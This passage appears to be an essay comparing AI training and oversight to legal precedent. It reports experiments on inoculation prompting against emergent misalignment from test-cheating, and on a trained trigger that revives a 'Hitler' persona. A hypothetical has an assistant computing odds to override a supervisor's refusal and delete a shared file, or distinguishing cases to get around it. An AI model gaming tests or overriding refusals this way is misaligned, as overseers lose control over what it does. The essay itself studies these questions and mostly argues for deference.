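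Anthropic has used inoculation in training its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues report that in the company's experiments with reinforcement learning, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from cheating by 75 to 90 percent. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a similar result with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, by training it on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that cheating was the easy way to pass. Without inoculation the model became broadly misaligned. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat but was about as well aligned as models that never had. (They note that another group found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.)

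Before training the model on the coding problems, they also trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described such cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating and defended that view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. The model's stated view of cheating was evidently a poor predictor of how later training would affect its other behavior.

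### Confining a behavior to its context

Inoculation resembles confining a decision to its facts, though none of these researchers compares it with precedent. A court that confines a decision keeps the old result for cases with the same facts and rejects the principle behind it everywhere else. Similarly, Tan and colleagues' model kept writing insecure code but mostly stopped giving malicious answers on other subjects. The teaching requests are more like distinguishing a case, because they supply a reason for insecure code that a sensible person could accept.

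Inoculation can tie a behavior to one instruction without settling which other instructions will trigger it, much as courts often confine a decision to its facts without specifying which facts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When the researchers later asked the model its name and requested that format, it answered "Hitler" 31 percent of the time. They then inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave that answer at most 1 percent of the time without the instruction, but close to 100 percent of the time with it. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the answer back at substantial rates, although it means the opposite.

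This exception reaches too far, to prompts that merely share some words with the original, whereas judges can read a confined decision so narrowly that it covers nothing new. With a different inoculating instruction, the behavior returned only under prompts very close to that instruction, so the boundary depends a great deal on the wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behavior when they produced internal activity closer to that of the training prompt. Similarity in internal activity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in text did, which may help developers find triggers that they wouldn't guess from the wording.

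Anthropic's training may make its exceptions narrower because its models learn from their own answers and write out their reasoning first. Dubiński and colleagues imitated both features in models trained to give false answers to trivia questions. Under the original inoculating instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6 percent of the time after learning from its own answers and 21.6 percent after learning from another model's. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1 percent when the training answers included reasoning and 18.4 percent when they didn't. The reasoning often included a statement that the user wanted a wrong answer, so it may have worked the same way as the teacher's request.

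A developer can also show the model where the exception stops. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside 5 percent of the examples, chosen to show the wanted behavior without the unwanted one. They paired these with a variety of ordinary prompts and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. The other examples kept the inoculating instruction. Across six combinations of model and behavior, models trained this way showed the unwanted behavior less often under unrelated prompts than models trained with standard inoculation, and on average they kept more of the wanted behavior.

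This resembles a court deciding a few more cases to show that a confined decision doesn't cover them. It works only if those cases are decided correctly. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues included examples of the bad behavior in the supposedly clean group, that behavior appeared much more often in ordinary use. Wrongly inoculating a clean example did little harm, so a developer who can't tell whether an example is clean should leave it under the inoculating instruction.

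## Should an earlier human judgment bind an AI or only inform it?

Training methods such as PrefO2O treat an old human judgment as evidence and adjust how much it counts. A common-law judge, by contrast, sometimes has to follow an earlier decision that she is sure was wrong. Should an AI ever have to do the same?

Suppose a supervisor refused to let an AI assistant delete a large file because it was in a shared folder, although nobody had opened the folder for two years. The assistant later finds a similar file in another shared folder that has also gone unopened for two years, and the two cases have no relevant difference. It calculates that deleting this file would almost certainly do no harm, and that the refusal was probably too cautious. If the refusal is only evidence of what the company wants, the access records may outweigh it. If the refusal is binding, the assistant must leave the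 file alone or ask the supervisor to reconsider.

### Two kinds of authority

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a decision has theoretical authority when the circumstances in which it was made are good reasons to think it correct, for example because the decision-maker had plenty of time and all the evidence. A decision has practical authority when it helps to make the law what it is. Common-law precedents have unusually strong practical authority, since even mistaken ones bind later courts. Caputo quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who saw this as the core of the system.

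Court decisions that aren't officially binding can still have a lot of influence. In France, court decisions officially don't make law. The law of civil wrongs rests on five fairly short articles of the Civil Code, and a judgment must cite at least one of them. But lawyers regularly cite a vast body of earlier cases in argument, and these help judges decide, although the judgments never mention them.

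Under ordinary training, preference labels at most inform an AI and do not bind it. A reward model may even rank a pair of responses differently from the person who judged it, if the other labels support the opposite ranking.

Some invented numbers show what this means for the shared file. Before it considers the refusal, the assistant is 90 percent confident that deletion is right. The supervisor is right about such questions 80 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of deletion after her refusal are

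$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 2.25$$

which is a probability of about 69 percent, so the assistant deletes the file. If a second supervisor had independently refused as well, the probability would fall to 36 percent and the assistant would leave the file alone. If the first refusal had practical authority, it would be enough by itself, however confident the assistant was.

The result depends heavily on whether the assistant's 90 percent confidence is accurate. If the assistant is right only 60 percent of the time when it is that confident, the correct figure after one refusal is 27 percent, and it should have deferred. An overconfident assistant would make this mistake without noticing.

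### Four arguments for precedent

People usually feel free to change their minds about their own decisions, while institutions often treat their past decisions as a constraint. An AI system that makes similar decisions for millions of people resembles an institution in this respect. The encyclopedia examines four arguments for precedent, based on consistency, expectations, replicability and law-making, and we can test whether each applies to preference labels.

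It seems unfair to treat two people differently when their cases are alike. That is a good reason to consider past decisions, but it doesn't justify repeating a mistake. Suppose a moderator wrongly removes a comment that quotes a slur in order to object to it. Removing the next such comment would treat both posters equally but badly. It would be better to restore the first comment. If the earlier mistake had favored someone, her undeserved luck wouldn't entitle anyone else to the same.

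Consistency matters more when several answers are acceptable. Some legal systems let a person who innocently buys stolen goods keep them, while the common law returns them to the original owner. Arguably the buyer and the owner have equally good claims, and the law just has to pick one. Once a court has picked, fairness is a reason for later courts to do the same. An AI that assigns meeting rooms might face a similar tie between the team that asked first and the team that has waited longest since its last booking. If a manager decides for the team that asked first, the AI should apply that rule to other teams too. The common law makes precedent binding in other kinds of cases as well, not only in ties like these.

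A developer would need to know which judgments broke a tie between equally good answers, but a label doesn't record that. An even split among labelers isn't conclusive evidence of a tie, because half of them may have misread the instructions.

Whether a judgment was a mistake also depends on the surrounding rules. Courts in some countries let parents recover the cost of raising a healthy child born after a negligently performed sterilization, and courts in others don't. Both may be right, given the rest of their law. Similarly, a moderator may be right to remove a comment under one forum's rules, but an AI that copies her decision in a forum with different rules may be wrong.

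The argument from expectations is that an institution should follow its past decisions because people plan their lives around them. The encyclopedia calls this circular, because people can legitimately expect an institution to follow its past decisions only if it has a practice of doing so or some independent reason to. A company that orders stationery in January may lead the supplier to hope for another order, but the supplier has no right to one. An institution can also announce that a particular decision sets no precedent, and a labeler could mark a judgment the same way.

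Users generally can't plan around preference labels because they never see them, but they do see how an assistant behaves. If it has left shared folders alone for a year, someone may start keeping her only copy of a document in one. Her reliance is a good reason for the developer to warn her before changing the assistant's behavior. That reason would be just as strong if nobody had ever labeled anything, because it comes from how the assistant has behaved.

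Replicability, a term from the legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg, means that others can use the same materials and methods as a court to make an informed prediction of what it will decide. Judges disagree and make mistakes, so their decisions are easier to predict if they have to follow earlier ones, including some bad ones. Of the four arguments, this one best supports following mistaken decisions. According to the encyclopedia, though, it probably doesn't justify a practice as strict as the common law's, because predictability has to be weighed against how bad the old decision is.

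For an AI, this argument is strongest when the earlier judgments are published with reasons, because users could consult them as lawyers consult law reports. It is weak when the judgments are a million labels used to train a reward model. The model may give the same answer a score of 7.2 every time, but nobody can read the labels and predict what it will do with a new request.

The last argument is that courts need the power to fill gaps in the law and improve it. Labelers fill gaps too. When their instructions ask for the more helpful answer, they partly decide what "helpful" means by choosing between a short answer and a thorough one. But as the encyclopedia points out, wanting to improve the law is a reason to let courts overrule old decisions, not to make them follow those decisions. For labels, the same reasoning supports giving someone the job of correcting them.

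### Limiting an AI's room to argue

Another reason to make some human decisions binding on an AI is that a capable assistant that treats a refusal as evidence can nearly always find more evidence on the other side. The usual case for precedent includes no close counterpart to this reason. An assistant asked to free up disk space, for example, can check the access records, look up who owns the folder and compare the file with a hundred earlier deletions that went well. Each finding makes it a little more confident, and it may never search as hard for signs that the supervisor was right. If the refusal is binding, the assistant can't act on these findings until a person agrees with them.

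The rule would have to limit distinguishing as well as overruling. An assistant that acted on its own distinctions might face no appeal, as a lower court does. It could get around a refusal by noting that the new folder is on a different server. A safer rule would let it describe the difference to a person and wait for an answer. In the Case Law Grounding experiments, even people were usually less accurate when they were free to depart from the precedents they had selected.

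Anthropic has adopted a related priority for its Claude models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that *Claude's Constitution* (2026) ranks safety, meaning not undermining human oversight, above ethics for now. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. That reason supports giving practical authority to the people who oversee a model today much more than it supports giving it to old labels. Someone who stops an AI in the middle of a task can see what it is doing and change her mind, but a person who compared two button presses last year doesn't know that her choice now affects how a robot handles windows.

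### Why labelers are poor lawmakers

If labels bound an AI, the developers who choose the labelers and write their instructions would hold much of the power. Kolt and colleagues complain that most alignment methods train AI systems to follow company-written policies or satisfy individual users, and that the key choices are often opaque and lack public input. Law, at its best, comes from transparent processes that are accountable to the public. They mention efforts to narrow this gap, such as drawing principles from public deliberation and collecting judgments from more varied groups. Judgments made that way would have a better claim to authority, though they would still lack the authority of a court.

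Labelers also make mistakes. Using several labelers helps if their mistakes are independent. If each of five labelers is right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right about 94 percent of the time. But if they all watch the same video and it doesn't show a scratch on the cabinet, their unanimous vote is no more reliable than one person's opinion.

Caputo mentions *jurisprudence constante*, a doctrine from civil-law countries under which decisions acquire something like the force of precedent only after a long series of courts has decided the same way. In 1929 the American lawyer Robert Henry argued that this approach might be better than the common-law system. A developer could likewise treat a single label as evidence and give more authority to a judgment that many people have reached separately, preferably under different conditions.

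The people affected by the new task have usually had no say. In court, someone who loses because of a precedent at least gets a hearing, where she can argue that her case is different. When a user's cleaning robot starts at midnight because it was trained on labels that favored starting promptly, the neighbors have no such chance to object.

### The Oversight Board's rule

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has set up the Oversight Board, an independent body of 11 to 40 members, to review its choices to remove posts or leave them up. The Board publishes its reasons and has a written rule for applying its decisions to posts it hasn't seen. In its charter, the Board commits to seeking cases with the greatest potential to guide later decisions (Oversight Board, 2023). Its bylaws set out what Meta must do after a ruling (Oversight Board, 2025). Together the two documents give a ruling four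 degrees of force.

| Where the ruling applies | Its force |
|---|---|
| The post in the case | Binding. Meta must comply within seven days unless that could break the law |
| "Identical content with parallel context" | Meta must check for such posts, and act on them if it decides it has the technical and operational capacity |
| "Separate and similar contexts" | Rulings inform Meta when it refines its policies |
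| Later cases before the Board | "Highly persuasive" if the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar |

So a ruling can govern near-copies but only informs Meta about cases that merely resemble the original. This is close to the difference between precedent and analogy. Near-copies must match in context as well as content because the same content can serve different purposes. For example, a news organization and an admirer of the killers might post the same photograph of a massacre. A program that compares images would find the posts identical, so only the context distinguishes them, but the bylaws' list of definitions doesn't include "parallel context".

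The Board can also ask Meta for posts similar to the disputed one before it rules, though Meta may refuse for reasons such as privacy. A developer could similarly show labelers some examples of the target task before they judge the source task.

How binding the Oversight Board's rulings are is open to dispute. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a critique in a Harvard law journal, argues that they have force only as long as Meta agrees they do. Meta's promises give the Board some protection, because under the relevant part of the bylaws Meta can't take away an existing power unless two-thirds of the members consent. But the Board also needs Meta's money, which is now secure through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026).

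The Oversight Board's policy recommendations don't bind Meta, so they provide a rough test of how much advice can achieve. The Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* reports that it had made 317 recommendations since 2021, and that 74 percent were complete, in progress or, by Meta's account, things Meta already did. That last group inflates the figure, since advice to do what Meta was already doing changed nothing. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025.

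### One cartoon and 215 appeals

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a case that clearly shows the danger of applying a judgment automatically. The original judgment came from Meta's own reviewers. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police. It showed three officers with batons beating a person on the ground.

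A reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to one of Meta's Media Matching Service banks, a collection of images related to criminal organizations. The software turns each image in a bank into a string of data called a hash and searches Meta's platforms for matching posts. In January 2022, 16 months after the user posted the cartoon, the system removed it. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different policy, on violence and incitement. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

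The system had also removed other copies of the cartoon. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals. Each successful appeal restored one post but did not reverse the original judgment, so the cartoon stayed in the bank and the system could keep removing other copies. An automatic alert about the appeals had gone to Meta's engineers around the time the user's post was removed, but the image was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case.

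Most of the failures discussed so far involved a poor fit between the old case and the new one. Here the posts contained the same image, so better matching would not have helped. The original judgment was wrong. As a safeguard, Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image entered this kind of bank. If each reviewer independently made a given mistake 5 percent of the time, both would make it only once in 400 cases. But two people who follow the same instructions and look at the same violent picture can easily make the same mistake.

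Automatic matching also made the correction easy to spread. After the Board took the case, Meta restored the other copies and canceled the penalties on the users' accounts, which helped people who had never appealed. Nobody outside Meta can say how many such people there were, because Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals. Without that total, the 98 percent success rate for appeals doesn't show how often the banks make mistakes.

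The Board recommended that a high rate of successful appeals should lead Meta to reconsider the image in the bank, not just the individual posts. Meta accepted this in part in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023. It expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which stops enforcement against a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals so that people can review the image again. With a threshold of ten successful appeals, Meta could have stopped removing the cartoon long before the 215th appeal. Meta declined to publish the banks' error rates broken down by policy, saying they could confuse people without more context.

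Platforms still seem to get many disputed decisions wrong. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and several social media platforms, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. People mostly dispute decisions they think are wrong, so the error rate for all decisions is probably much lower. But a developer who trained an AI on a platform's past decisions would still be copying the disputed ones.

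An AI developer could build a similar circuit breaker. If people keep reversing what a robot does at windows, she should correct each attempt and also check the labels from the button task that led to the behavior. That requires a record of which old labels influenced which new behavior. PrefO2O could keep such a record because it matches comparisons individually, but an ordinary reward model blends all its labels into one set of parameters.

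### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution favors judgment over following particular rules closely. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic writes that models need to generalize, or be able "to apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". Anthropic worries that a model trained to always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic might start to behave as if following procedure mattered more than helping people. That would be unintended transfer of the kind seen with insecure code. Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions, which apply no matter how good the argument for an exception seems.

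OpenAI's guidance is more directly relevant to how far a user's approval extends. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, adds that an assistant working on its own should fill in missing details while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

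Suppose a user approved deleting some old screenshots last week, and today she asks the assistant to clear some space. Her earlier approval is useful evidence that she won't miss another batch of screenshots. Applying it to her family videos would assume much more about what she wants, and a mistake could be permanent, so the assistant should ask before deleting them.

Refusals should carry more weight than approvals. If the assistant wrongly assumes that an old refusal still applies, the user usually loses a minute answering a question, but if it wrongly extends an old approval, she may lose the videos. An assistant can therefore reasonably treat a refusal as binding until she withdraws it, and an approval as only evidence once the task has changed. This rule has exceptions. If she has told the assistant never to call her at night, and its sensors detect a gas leak at three in the morning,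 it can't ask her to reconsider without calling her.
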